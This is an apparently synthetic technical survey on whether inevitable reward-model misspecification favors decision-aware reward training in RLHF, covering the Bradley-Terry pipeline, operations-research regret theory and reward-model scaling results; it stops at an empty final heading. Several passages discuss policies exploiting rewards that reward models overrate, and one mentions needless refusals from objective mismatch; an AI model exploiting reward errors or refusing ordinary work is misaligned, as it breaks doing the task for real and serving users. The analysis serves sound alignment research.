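# Whether inevitable misspecification of reward models favors decision-aware reward training

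## The argument for training reward models by the behavior they induce

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system, usually a language model, on people's judgments of its outputs. People cannot score every output during training, so developers first fit a reward model, a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that stands in for human judgment. They then train the language model to produce responses with high numbers. Developers usually fit the reward model to predict human judgments as well as possible, and consider the language model's behavior only afterwards. Some researchers object to this order, though most make only part of the argument. No reward model matches human values exactly, so they think developers should choose one for the behavior that results from optimizing against it.

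### The standard pipeline

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain the pipeline's three stages to statisticians in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on responses that people wrote. Annotators then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, since picking the better of two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. In PRISM, a dataset with 1,500 participants from 75 countries, one participant compared two language models' answers to a query about who the South African president was. One model answered Jacob Zuma; the other named Cyril Ramaphosa and warned that political positions can change. The participant preferred the second.

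The Bradley-Terry model turns such choices into scores. It assumes that the probability of a preference depends only on the difference between two rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response, $y_l$ the other one, $r$ the reward, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ a curve that squeezes any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Developers usually build the reward model from a language model by swapping its output layer for one that returns a single number. They then adjust its parameters, written $\phi$, to minimize the negative log-likelihood of the $n$ comparisons:

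$$L(\phi) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r_\phi(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)$$

The loss is small when the reward model scores the preferred responses clearly higher than the rejected ones. It depends only on differences between rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change it.

The last stage turns scores into behavior. A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that maps an input to a distribution over outputs, and a language model is one such rule. Developers look for the policy that solves

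$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r_\phi(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, $\rho$ the distribution of prompts, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a reference policy, typically the fine-tuned model from the first stage. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference, and $\beta > 0$ sets the price of moving. The penalty guards against an imperfect reward model: without it, training can push the policy far from its starting point and into responses that the reward model overrates. It is a partial guard. If the policy class is rich enough, the exact solution multiplies each response's reference probability by $\exp(r_\phi(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales. At $\beta = 0.1$, a response that the reward model overrates by 1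 gains a factor of about 22,000 over one that it scores correctly.

In practice, developers approximate this solution, commonly with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that improves the policy in small steps. An alternative that takes less compute is best-of-N sampling, which draws $N$ responses from the unchanged language model and returns the one with the highest reward.

### Two ways to choose the parameters

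The true reward, $r^*$, is the score an output would get if judged by the human values behind the comparisons. Nobody observes it directly, so researchers choose a stand-in for it in experiments. An optimizer is a procedure that turns a reward model into behavior at a particular strength, such as PPO at some $\beta$ or best-of-N at some $N$. The induced policy is the policy the optimizer returns for a given reward model. The decision class is the set of policies or outputs the optimizer can choose from. Regret is the true reward of the best policy in that class minus the true reward of the policy obtained.

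A class of reward models is misspecified when none of its members equals the true reward, up to a constant shift. More data of the same kind fixes ordinary estimation error but not misspecification. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) instead calls a reward misspecified when the policy that an agent derives from it fails the user's expectations. The argument needs the first definition, because under the second, misspecification leads to bad behavior by definition.

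Now let $\pi[r]$ be the policy that the optimizer induces from a reward $r$, and let $V^*(\pi)$ be the KL-penalized objective above with $r^*$ in place of $r_\phi$. The two methods choose $\phi$ as follows:

$$\text{Two-stage:}\quad \hat\phi = \arg\min_\phi L(\phi) \qquad\qquad \text{Integrated:}\quad \hat\phi = \arg\max_\phi V^*\big(\pi[r_\phi]\big)$$

Both then deploy $\pi[r_{\hat\phi}]$. In operations research, the first method is called estimate-then-optimize and the second integrated estimation-optimization. In machine learning, the second is also called decision-aware or decision-focused training. If the class contains $r^*$ and unlimited comparisons cover all the responses, the two methods perform equally well, because maximizing likelihood recovers $r^*$ and no other reward induces a better policy.

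### The premises

The case for integrated training runs:

1. Every reward model is misspecified.
2. A misspecified reward model must err somewhere, whatever its parameters.
3. Likelihood spreads the errors so as to predict comparisons well, without regard to what the errors do to behavior.
4. Therefore developers should choose the parameters by the behavior they induce.

Suppose, for example, that a prompt has three possible responses, of one, two and three pages, with true rewards of 0, 1 and −3. The reward model can only multiply the number of pages by a weight $w$, so no value of $w$ fits the true rewards. Nine-tenths of the comparisons are between the one-page and two-page responses, and the rest are between the two-page and three-page responses. With unlimited comparisons, maximum-likelihood training gives $w \approx 0.66$. An optimizer that chooses the highest-scoring response then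 returns three pages, for a regret of 4. Integrated training gives a negative $w$, so the optimizer returns one page, for a regret of 1, even though this reward model misranks the pair that makes up most of the data.

The first premise is that reward models are inevitably misspecified. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (2018) calls misspecification "inevitable in problems of genuine interest", though it is about agents that learn a model of their environment. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) says that the true relationship between people's preferences and their behavior is much more complex than any of the standard models. For language models, *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) says more cautiously that the assumption of a correct model class often fails in practice,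 and cites a well-known system whose reward model had 6 billion parameters while its policy had 175 billion. None of this proves the premise, but it would be surprising if a network of fixed size, fitted under a very simple theory of human choice, could represent human values exactly.

The first premise does not establish how large the reward model's errors are. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) shows that when a learner infers rewards from human demonstrations, arbitrarily small flaws in the assumed model of the human can produce large errors in the inferred reward. Under a further assumption about the shape of the human's policy, though, the reward error grows at most in proportion to the flaw, and the paper's experiments mostly resembled this second case. The second premise is true by definition, but it does not establish how much the error matters,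 since "somewhere" may be a place that no optimizer ever visits.

Most of the weight therefore rests on the third premise, and Shi and colleagues supply the mathematics for it. They compare the direction in which each objective pushes the parameters. Leaving out the prompt and constant factors, and writing $\Delta r$ for $r(y) - r(y')$, the two directions are

$$\text{Likelihood:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\mu}\big[\big(\sigma(\Delta r^*) - \sigma(\Delta r_\phi)\big)\nabla_\phi \Delta r_\phi\big]$$

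$$\text{Behavior:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi[r_\phi]}\big[\big(\Delta r^* - \Delta r_\phi\big)\nabla_\phi \Delta r_\phi\big]$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution that the compared responses came from and $\nabla_\phi \Delta r_\phi$ is the change of parameters that raises the modeled difference fastest. The formulas differ in two places. Likelihood weighs a pair of responses by how often it turns up in the comparison data; the behavioral objective weighs it by how often the induced policy produces it. And likelihood corrects errors in probabilities, where the behavioral objective corrects errors in rewards. If one response truly leads another by 5 and the reward model makes the lead 10, the two probabilities are 99.3% and just under 100%. Likelihood barely registers the difference, while the reward is off by 5.

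Liu and colleagues make the same argument on statistical grounds. They argue that reward models should be judged by the loss of true reward at the response the optimizer selects. A small average error over the observed comparisons does not bound this loss, they write, because optimization concentrates on responses that the reward model overrates. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the reward into a true part and a spurious feature that annotators happened to favor, and constructs a two-point example in which RLHF lowers the rate of acceptable outputs even though the reward looked predictive in training. There is also some evidence from trained models. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained on it, and finds that reward models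 of similar accuracy produced policies that performed differently.

The argument supports its conclusion less firmly than it seems to, because better-placed data can sometimes produce the same behavior with the old loss. In the made-up case, dividing the comparisons equally between the two pairs would turn the likelihood estimate negative, to about −0.51, and give the same behavior as integrated training. The conclusion is also hard to apply in practice because $V^*$ contains the true reward, which nobody can observe. Developers must estimate it, for instance by asking annotators about outputs of the induced policy.

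### Where the argument comes from

The argument comes partly from model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a dynamics model (a prediction of the next state from the current state and action) and then uses it to solve a control task. A dynamics model that predicts accurately on average may not earn the agent the most task reward, a gap that Nathan Lambert and co-authors called objective mismatch in 2020. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* had already made the related point that an agent can learn the dynamics and the reward separately if its model class can represent the true dynamics, but that the two problems are "inherently entangled" if it cannot.

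In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra extend the term "objective mismatch" from model-based reinforcement learning to RLHF. They describe three parts that developers build separately but assume to be linked: the reward model, the policy and the final evaluations. In practice, reward models agree with at most 60 to 75% of held-out human choices, and developers commonly assume that the system improves as long as its reward rises. Lambert and Calandra attribute faults such as verbosity and needless refusals to the mismatch. However, they don't go as far as endorsing integrated training. The nearest equivalent in model-based work is a differentiable simulator, and they write that the complexity of RLHF makes such solutions less desirable.

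The idea of training reward models by the behavior they induce comes from decision-focused learning. Donti and co-authors (2017) trained predictive models through the stochastic optimization problems that used the predictions. Elmachtoub and Grigas devised a loss that measures how much worse the decision based on a prediction is than the best decision. *Learning MDPs from Features* (Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to sequential decisions with unknown rewards or dynamics. Its gradient is a product of three factors: how the evaluation changes with the policy, how the policy changes with the predicted parameters, and how the predictions change with the predictive model's weights. The second factor takes the most computation, because calculating it exactly requires inverting a matrix with as many rows as the policy has parameters. Wang and colleagues therefore approximated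 it by sampling and using a simplified matrix. *DT²* (2026) notes that the need to differentiate through the optimizer can still limit how complex the models and policies are. Wang and colleagues also had logged rewards with which to evaluate a policy, whereas RLHF has only comparisons.

Two works on reward models come close to the full argument. *PARL* (2023) starts from the original form of RLHF, which alternates between training a policy, collecting comparisons of its behavior and refitting the reward. The refitting step ignores that the comparisons depend on the policy, and so on the reward itself, which *PARL* says leads to "an incorrect objective to learn a reward parameter". *PARL* instead nests the policy problem inside the reward problem. Shi and colleagues come closer. They reason in an appendix that if the goal is a policy that does well under the true reward, reward learning should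 maximize the true value of the induced policy, and that this aim "does not align with maximizing MLE" (maximum likelihood). But they recommend drawing comparisons from near the current policy or replacing the Bradley-Terry loss, which is milder than their premises would suggest. Neither work argues that developers should train for behavior because misspecification is inevitable. The four-step argument therefore combines a first premise from the literature on misspecification, a third from Shi and colleagues and a conclusion from decision-focused learning.

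The argument faces two objections. First, the advantage is tied to one decision class and one optimizer. If responses in the made-up case are capped at two pages, the likelihood estimate gives the best answer available, while the integrated one still gives a single page. The integrated estimate lacks what Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, count as a notable strength of separately estimated models, that they can be reused on new tasks without returning to the data. Second, some misspecification changes no decision. According to *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), mistaking the optimal advantage (how far an action falls short of the best one available) for the reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged.

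## Statistical theory on when integrated training has lower regret

If every reward model is misspecified, the case for integrated training depends on whether misspecification alone is enough to favor it. Researchers at Columbia University have studied this question in three papers on operations-research problems, such as how much stock to order. They find that with unlimited data, integrated training never does worse than two-stage training, and it can do better only if the model is misspecified. With limited data, two-stage training can still do better when the misspecification is slight. When the misspecification is severe, a third method that uses no model beats both.

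### The problem and the three methods

Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, start from a person who must settle on a decision $w$ before a random outcome $z$ occurs. The person knows the cost $c(w,z)$ of every decision under every outcome, but not the distribution $P$ that outcomes come from. They have only $n$ independent past outcomes, $z_1$ to $z_n$. The best decision has the lowest expected cost:

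$$w^* = \arg\min_w v_0(w), \qquad v_0(w) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\big[c(w,z)\big]$$

The regret of a decision $w$ is $v_0(w) - v_0(w^*)$. One test case is the newsvendor problem, in which a retailer orders stock before knowing demand, then pays for each unsold unit and each unit of unmet demand.

A model is a family of distributions $P_\theta$, one for each value of the parameter $\theta$. It is well-specified if some $P_\theta$ equals $P$. For each $\theta$ there is a decision $w_\theta$ that would be best if outcomes followed $P_\theta$. So $\theta$ plays the part of the reward model's parameters $\phi$, $w_\theta$ that of the induced policy, and $v_0$ that of the true value $V^*$ with the sign reversed. The three methods are:

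$$\text{Two-stage:}\quad \hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \log p_\theta(z_i), \quad\text{then } w_{\hat\theta}$$

$$\text{Integrated:}\quad \hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n c(w_\theta, z_i), \quad\text{then } w_{\hat\theta}$$

$$\text{Sample average approximation:}\quad \hat w = \arg\min_w \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n c(w, z_i)$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probability density of $P_\theta$. Sample average approximation doesn't use the model, and the retailer chooses the order that would have cost least on past demand. With integrated training, the retailer judges orders by the same past costs but can choose only among orders that are optimal under some $P_\theta$.

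### Why the ordering reverses

If the model is well-specified, the regret of all three methods shrinks to zero like $1/n$ as data accumulate, so Elmachtoub and colleagues compare the limiting distributions of regret multiplied by $n$. They prove that two-stage training has the best distribution and sample average approximation the worst, in the strong sense that, for any threshold, the limiting scaled regret is least likely to exceed it under two-stage training and most likely to under sample average approximation.

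The reason is that the expected cost is flat near its minimum, so a small error in $\theta$ costs only its square:

$$R(w_\theta) \approx \tfrac12(\theta-\theta_0)^\top H\,(\theta-\theta_0)$$

where $\theta_0$ is the true parameter and $H$ the curvature of the expected cost. Two-stage and integrated training share the same $H$. They differ only in how much $\hat\theta$ scatters around $\theta_0$, and by the Cramér-Rao bound, a classical result in statistics, maximum likelihood scatters least in large samples when the model is right. Sample average approximation does worse still because it ignores that the best decision must be one of the $w_\theta$.

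Suppose a retailer orders one product, and an unmet unit costs 5 and an unsold unit costs 1, as in the researchers' newsvendor experiments. The best order is the level that demand stays below five times in six. If demand is normal with a standard deviation of 1, that is the mean plus 0.97. A two-stage retailer who knows the standard deviation averages past demand and adds 0.97. An integrated retailer picks the order that would have cost least in the past, which is the level that five-sixths of past demand fell below. (Sample average approximation gives the same order here, because every order is $w_\theta$ for some $\theta$.) The variance of that sample level is 2.2 times the variance of the sample average, so average regret is about $1.67/n$ for the integrated retailer and $0.75/n$ for the two-stage one. Both approach the best order as data accumulates, but the integrated retailer needs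 more than twice as much data to reach the same average regret.

Misspecification changes the limits themselves. Two-stage training then converges to the parameter whose distribution is closest to $P$ in Kullback-Leibler divergence, written $\theta^{\mathrm{KL}}$. Integrated training converges to the parameter whose decision is cheapest under $P$, written $\theta^*$. Their limiting regrets are

$$\kappa_{\text{two}} = v_0(w_{\theta^{\mathrm{KL}}}) - v_0(w^*) \;\ge\; \kappa_{\text{int}} = v_0(w_{\theta^*}) - v_0(w^*) \;\ge\; 0$$

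while the regret of sample average approximation still goes to zero. The first inequality is true almost by definition, since $\theta^*$ is the parameter that minimizes the true cost. Suppose the retailer believes that the standard deviation is 5 when it is really 1. The two-stage retailer estimates the mean correctly, adds 4.84 instead of 0.97 and pays a regret of 3.34 forever. The integrated retailer ends up with a $\theta$ that is 3.87 below the true mean, which is a poor estimate of mean demand but leads to exactly the right order.

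Integrated training sometimes reduces regret only slightly. In the main misspecified experiment by Elmachtoub and colleagues, the retailer stocks five products. True demand for product $j$ was normal with mean $3j$ and standard deviation 1. The model set the mean to $j\theta$, with a single unknown $\theta$ for all five products, and wrongly took the standard deviations to be 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Those settings imply limiting regrets of about 7.6 for two-stage training, 6.8 for integrated training and 0 for sample average approximation, so integrated training removes only about a tenth of the regret that two-stage training incurs with this model. It does so by lowering the estimate of $\theta$ from 3 to about 2.85, which reduces the excess stock of the first four products but leaves too little of the fifth.

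The researchers ran this experiment with 10 to 50 past observations and 50 random seeds. Two-stage training had the lowest regret and sample average approximation the highest when the standard deviations were correct, and the order reversed when they were wrong. Both results held at every sample size. The pattern was the same when the researchers capped the total order at 40 units, when demand depended on observed features, and in a portfolio problem with 100 seeds. In a separate check with two products, the correct model and 500 simulations, the probabilities of large regret followed the order the theorem predicts. The researchers chose the form of these small problems, so the experiments do more to confirm the theorems than to test how often real problems resemble these.

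Two-stage training can have a larger advantage on linear problems, where the cost is linear in the decision. According to Elmachtoub and colleagues, Hu, Kallus and Mao showed in 2022 that two-stage training can converge much faster than integrated training on these problems if the model is well-specified. In the nonlinear problems above, the two methods converge at the same rate and differ only in the constant. The linear result may apply better to a policy trained without a KL penalty, because expected reward is linear in the probabilities the policy assigns to each response. Adding the penalty makes the problem nonlinear.

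### The gap between the two limiting regrets

The 2023 theorems can't be taken literally for a realistic amount of data. They imply that two-stage training is best for a perfect model and worst for a model with any flaw, however small, that affects the limiting decision. In the researchers' own experiments, which moved the assumed standard deviations away from the true ones in steps, two-stage training stayed ahead while the model was nearly right, and the order reversed gradually.

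Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, deal with this by measuring the misspecification. Their main measure is the gap between the two limiting regrets:

$$\delta = v_0(w_{\theta^{\mathrm{KL}}}) - v_0(w_{\theta^*}) = \kappa_{\text{two}} - \kappa_{\text{int}}$$

$\delta$ depends on how misspecification affects decisions. A retailer may wrongly assume that demand is normal, but if the mean plus 0.97 is still the right order, then $\delta = 0$ and integrated training has no advantage in the limit. $\delta$ can also be zero when both methods do badly, because it compares them with each other and not with the best decision.

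They then expand the regret of each method in powers of $1/\sqrt n$:

$$R_{\text{two}} \approx \kappa_{\text{two}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt n}N + \frac1n G_{\text{two}}, \qquad R_{\text{int}} \approx \kappa_{\text{int}} + \frac1n G_{\text{int}}$$

$N$ is a normal variable with mean zero, and $G_{\text{two}}$ and $G_{\text{int}}$ are the random quadratic terms from before. Integrated training is at least as good in both of the first two terms, which the paper calls a "universal double benefit". The $1/\sqrt n$ term vanishes for integrated training because $\theta^*$ minimizes the true cost, so small errors around it hardly change the cost. $\theta^{\mathrm{KL}}$ generally isn't a minimum, so a small error there raises or lowers the cost in proportion to its size. Since $N$ averages to zero, the second benefit makes regret less variable but has little effect on its average.

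The third term has no fixed ordering. If the model is close enough to well-specified, two-stage training has the better one, for the same reason as before: maximum likelihood scatters less. Whether that outweighs $\delta$ depends on the amount of data. If one averages the two expansions, the methods break even at roughly

$$n \approx \frac{\mathbb{E}[G_{\text{int}}] - \mathbb{E}[G_{\text{two}}]}{\delta}$$

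and two-stage training has the lower average regret below that. Go back to the retailer with one product, and suppose that the assumed standard deviation is 1.1 when the truth is 1. The model is wrong, and $\delta$ is positive, at about 0.0068. Yet two-stage training is better on average until the retailer has about 145 observations. With an assumed standard deviation of 1.2, $\delta$ rises to about 0.026 and the break-even point falls to about 40.

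Elmachtoub and colleagues state their 2025 results as probabilities of large regret instead of averages. For any threshold between $\kappa_{\text{int}}$ and $\kappa_{\text{two}}$, with enough data, regret almost surely exceeds the threshold under two-stage training and almost surely doesn't under integrated training. Far above both limits, if the third term favors two-stage training, extremely large regrets are rarer with it, up to an error that vanishes as data accumulate. This region begins further out when $\delta$ is larger. They consider this advantage relatively minor and confined to a restrictive setting, which is fair when $\delta$ is fixed and data are plentiful. When $\delta$ is tiny, however, the third term may account for most of the difference between the two methods.

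### Misspecification about as large as the sampling noise

With a fixed flaw and ever more data, the flaw always wins in the end. Lan, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization*, therefore let the flaw shrink as the data grow. They take a member of the model class, $P_{\theta_0}$, and tilt it slightly to get the true distribution. One of their ways of doing so is

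$$q_t(z) \propto p_{\theta_0}(z)\,\exp\big(t\,u(z)\big), \qquad t = n^{-\alpha}$$

The function $u$ is the direction of the misspecification, $t$ is its size, and $\alpha$ sets how fast the size falls as the sample grows. Letting the misspecification shrink keeps it on a scale comparable to the noise, so that neither drops out of the calculation. It is a mathematical device and doesn't imply that real demand depends on how many observations the retailer has. Sampling error has size $n^{-1/2}$, which gives three regimes. With 10,000 observations, sampling error is about 0.01, while a misspecification with $\alpha = 0.1$ has size 0.4 and one with $\alpha = 2$ has size 0.00000001.

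| | Mild ($\alpha > 1/2$) | Balanced ($\alpha = 1/2$) | Severe ($0 < \alpha < 1/2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | Lowest regret | Lowest variance, highest bias | Highest regret |
| Integrated | Middle | Middle on both | Middle |
| Sample average approximation | Highest regret | Highest variance, no bias | Lowest regret |

In the mild regime the flaw is too small to notice and the ordering is the one for a correct model. In the severe regime only the flaw matters. The balanced regime has no general winner. There the average of the limiting regret, again multiplied by $n$, splits into two parts:

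$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}(V C) + \tfrac12\, b^\top V b$$

where $C$ is the variance of the decision, $b$ its bias and $V$ the curvature of the expected cost. Two-stage training has the smallest first part and the largest second part. So integrated training wins only if it removes more bias than it adds variance, which is the earlier break-even condition in another form. The bias part also implies that $\delta$ grows with the square of the flaw. A model that is half as wrong has about a quarter of the $\delta$, and it takes about four times the data before integrated training pays off.

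Size isn't everything, because some directions do almost no harm. Lan and colleagues show that the bias of a method is

$$b = \mathbb{E}_{\theta_0}\big[u(z)\,\big(\mathrm{IF}(z) - \mathrm{IF}_{\text{SAA}}(z)\big)\big]$$

The influence function $\mathrm{IF}(z)$ describes how the method's decision shifts when the data contain slightly more of the outcome $z$, and $\mathrm{IF}_{\text{SAA}}(z)$ is the influence function for sample average approximation. To this order, a method is unbiased when the direction of the flaw is uncorrelated with $\mathrm{IF}(z) - \mathrm{IF}_{\text{SAA}}(z)$.

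In one such case, two-stage training has no first-order bias, whatever the costs are, because the true distribution differs from the model's by a tilt along the score, the derivative of $\log p_\theta(z)$ with respect to $\theta$. Such a tilt has the same first-order effect as changing $\theta$. Their example is the family of normal distributions with variance 1. Multiplying the density of the member with mean zero by $1 + tz$, and setting the result to zero where it would be negative, gives a distribution that isn't normal for any $t > 0$, so the model is misspecified. But for small $t$ it is nearly the normal distribution with mean $t$, and maximum likelihood finds that member without using the decision problem. This case differs from errors in a reward function that leave the induced policy exactly unchanged, but both weaken the inference from misspecification to worse decisions.

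Lan and colleagues again tested a newsvendor problem, in which product $j$ has mean demand $j\theta$, with $\theta_0 = 3$ and a standard deviation of 1. An unsold unit cost 5 and an unmet unit cost 1. They tilted demand in two directions, one built from the squares of the demands and the other from their squared deviations from the mean, and set $\alpha$ to 0.1, 0.5 and 2. Two-stage training had the lowest regret at $\alpha = 2$ and the highest at 0.1, with integrated training in the middle both times. Integrated training had the lowest regret at $\alpha = 0.5$, which is encouraging, but this result comes from two directions in one problem, and the theorem leaves the balanced case open.

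### What carries over to reward models

The argument therefore requires $\delta$ to be positive, meaning that the likelihood estimate leads to a worse policy than some other member of the class would. It also requires $\delta$ to be large relative to the noise from a finite set of comparisons. Neither condition follows from inevitable misspecification, which means only that no reward model in the class equals the true reward.

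Under the theory, sample average approximation has the lowest regret in the severe regime, and integrated training has the second lowest. Reward models may well be in this regime, since human values are complicated and developers have a lot of preference data. If so, the theory favors doing without a reward model over training one differently, and the case for doing without one gets stronger as the misspecification gets worse.

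Developers can't simply switch to sample average approximation, because learning that an annotator preferred one response to another doesn't reveal the true reward of either, let alone of a third response. A retailer who learns that demand was 7, by contrast, can work out what every possible order would have cost. Prompts pose a second problem because they are observed features on which the decision depends. Elmachtoub and colleagues point out that when the decision may depend on such features, sample average approximation overfits, because any rule that gives the best decision for each case in the data counts as optimal, whatever it does elsewhere. The usual remedy is to restrict the rules to some class, which for language models would mean fitting a policy network directly.

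Integrated training also suffers from the lack of true rewards. All three papers assume that it can measure exactly how well each candidate decision would have done under each past outcome. A developer can only estimate the induced policy's value, and the error in that estimate adds to the variance that already puts integrated training at a disadvantage. This would move the break-even point further out than the formulas place it.

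The theory also doesn't extend to neural networks. The theorems require a single best parameter, but many settings of a network's weights give the same function. The finite-sample bounds of Elmachtoub and colleagues contain an error term that grows like $q^{9/4}/\sqrt n$ for a model with $q$ parameters. For a reward model with 6 billion parameters, that is about $10^{22}/\sqrt n$, so unless the constants are extremely small, the bound on a probability exceeds 1 for any dataset that could exist. The papers are good evidence about which quantities matter, but a developer can't use them to determine which side of the break-even point a particular reward model is on.

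### How the gap depends on the optimizer

The advantage of integrated training and $\delta$ are both specific to one optimizer and one decision class. The newsvendor problem doesn't show this because the retailer always chooses the best order under the model, but the earlier example with pages does once we add a reference policy. Suppose responses to a prompt have length 0, 1, 2 or 3, with true rewards of 0, 1, 2 and −1. The reference policy produces them with probabilities 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. The reward model can only be $\theta$ times the length. We exclude $\theta = 0$, where all responses tie.

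With unlimited comparisons between pairs of responses from the reference policy, and annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry model, maximum likelihood gives $\theta \approx 0.22$. As with the pages, the longest response is bad but rare in the data, so an optimizer that always returns the highest-scoring response picks length 3, for a true reward of −1. Integrated training for that optimizer gives a negative $\theta$ and length 0, for a true reward of 0. So $\delta = 1$, and integrated training has lower regret. But a developer could get a true reward of 2 by picking the best response directly, without the reward class.

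Now keep both reward models and change only the optimizer or the responses it can choose from:

| Optimizer | True reward, two-stage ($\theta > 0$) | True reward, integrated for a full maximizer ($\theta < 0$) |
|---|---|---|
| Full maximization | −1 | 0 |
| Full maximization, length capped at 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| Best-of-16 | −0.44 | 0.00 |

If $\theta$ is positive, best-of-2 returns the longer of two draws. Lengths 0 to 3 then have probabilities 0.09, 0.27, 0.45 and 0.19, and the average true reward is $0.27 + 0.90 - 0.19 = 0.98$. If $\theta$ is negative, it returns the shorter draw, the probabilities are 0.51, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.01, and the average is 0.62. The reference policy averages 0.80 without optimization, so optimizing against the integrated reward model here is worse than not optimizing.

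Integrated training isn't to blame for that, since the developer trained for one optimizer and deployed another. Integrated training would choose a positive $\theta$ if it were redone for best-of-2 or with the length cap, but it would then induce the same policy as maximum likelihood, so $\delta$ would be zero. A weak optimizer mostly responds to the overall trend in the reference policy's outputs, where longer responses are better on average, and likelihood captures that trend. A strong optimizer selects either the longest or the shortest responses, and the longest response is worse than the shortest. In this example, the integrated reward model starts to do better than the two-stage one at 11 draws. Best-of-10 gives 0.04 with the two-stage model and 0.03 with the integrated one, while best-of-11 gives −0.06 and 0.02.

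## What can be wrong in a reward model, and what integrated training can correct

The premise that every reward model is misspecified can refer to three errors. The class of reward models may exclude the true reward because the models are too small or use the wrong features. The Bradley-Terry model may misdescribe how people choose between responses. Or people's choices may not reflect the values they are supposed to express. Integrated training can correct errors from the class of reward models and some from the model of human choice. It can't correct flawed judgments, because it relies on judgments to distinguish good behavior from bad.

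Only the first error is misspecification in the sense defined earlier. Even when the reward class contains the true reward, misleading data can cause training to miss it. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025) distinguish an inadequate reward class from a wrong model of preferences, and warn that either can lead to a worse policy. Flawed judgments are a separate problem, since they can mislead a developer who gets both the reward class and the preference model right.

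### Reward models that are too small or use the wrong features

Sometimes the true reward depends on something that no model in the class can express. In one test in *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026), the true reward includes products of two state variables, but the reward model can use only their squares, so no choice of weights makes it right. A restricted class can still contain the true reward, as in another test where the researchers fix three of the weights at their true values, which leaves less to learn.

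For language models, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) measured how much the size of the reward model matters in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. Their reward models are judges, language models that read two stories written for the same prompt and name the better one. A judge with 32 billion parameters, trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories ranked by votes, stood in for the true reward. It labeled about 21,800 pairs, and the researchers trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on its labels. They then trained a policy with each smaller judge, which ranked pairs of new stories the policy wrote during training. Finally, the 32-billion-parameter judge compared the policies' stories, and the researchers converted its verdicts into Elo ratings, as used in chess.

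Larger judges produced better policies. Among judges that gave a verdict without reasoning first, each doubling in judge size was associated with a policy rated about 136 Elo points higher, a lead that wins 69% of comparisons on the usual scale. A policy with 4 billion parameters peaked at 1,488 points when it learned from a judge of its own size and at 1,719 when it learned from the 14-billion judge. Among judges that reasoned first, the gain was 116 points per doubling but less steady, and the 8-billion judge did slightly better than the 14-billion one. These slopes are rough because they summarize only 16 configurations.

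Human error can't explain the gains, because the same 32-billion-parameter judge supplied both the labels and the final ratings. But larger language models may also learn more from the same 21,800 pairs, in which case the gains would reflect lower estimation error rather than less misspecification. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The best true reward that best-of-N sampling could reach grew roughly like $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. So some of the error that seems to come from too small a model class may come from too little data.

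### A wrong model of how people choose

Ye and colleagues list three doubtful consequences of the Bradley-Terry model. First, preferences must be transitive, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Experiments going back to 1954 have found that people's preferences often aren't transitive. Second, preferences can depend only on the prompt and the two responses, not on any other context. Third, people must choose rationally, although their feedback is often inconsistent.

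Annotators also have different preferences, and developers usually pool their choices. Suppose that 70% of annotators value response A above response B by 2 points of reward, while 30% value B above A by 8. If the true reward is the average over annotators, B leads by 1. But if each annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model, about 62% of the votes go to A, and a reward model trained on the pooled votes gives A a lead of 0.48. The mistake can't be detected from the data because the reward model fits the votes perfectly.

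Ye and colleagues propose a method that allows for a wrong reward class or a wrong preference model. They first train a more complex preference model, which need not assign rewards at all, and then use its predictions to reduce noise in fitting a simpler reward model. On Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, the resulting policy's responses won 53 to 98% of comparisons against nine existing methods. This is weaker evidence against Bradley-Terry than it seems, because the extra terms in the loss cancel on average when the responses come from a known reference policy. With unlimited data, the method therefore converges to the same reward model as ordinary likelihood. It makes the estimate less noisy but does not change $\delta$, the gap between the limiting regrets.

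### Judgments that depart from people's values

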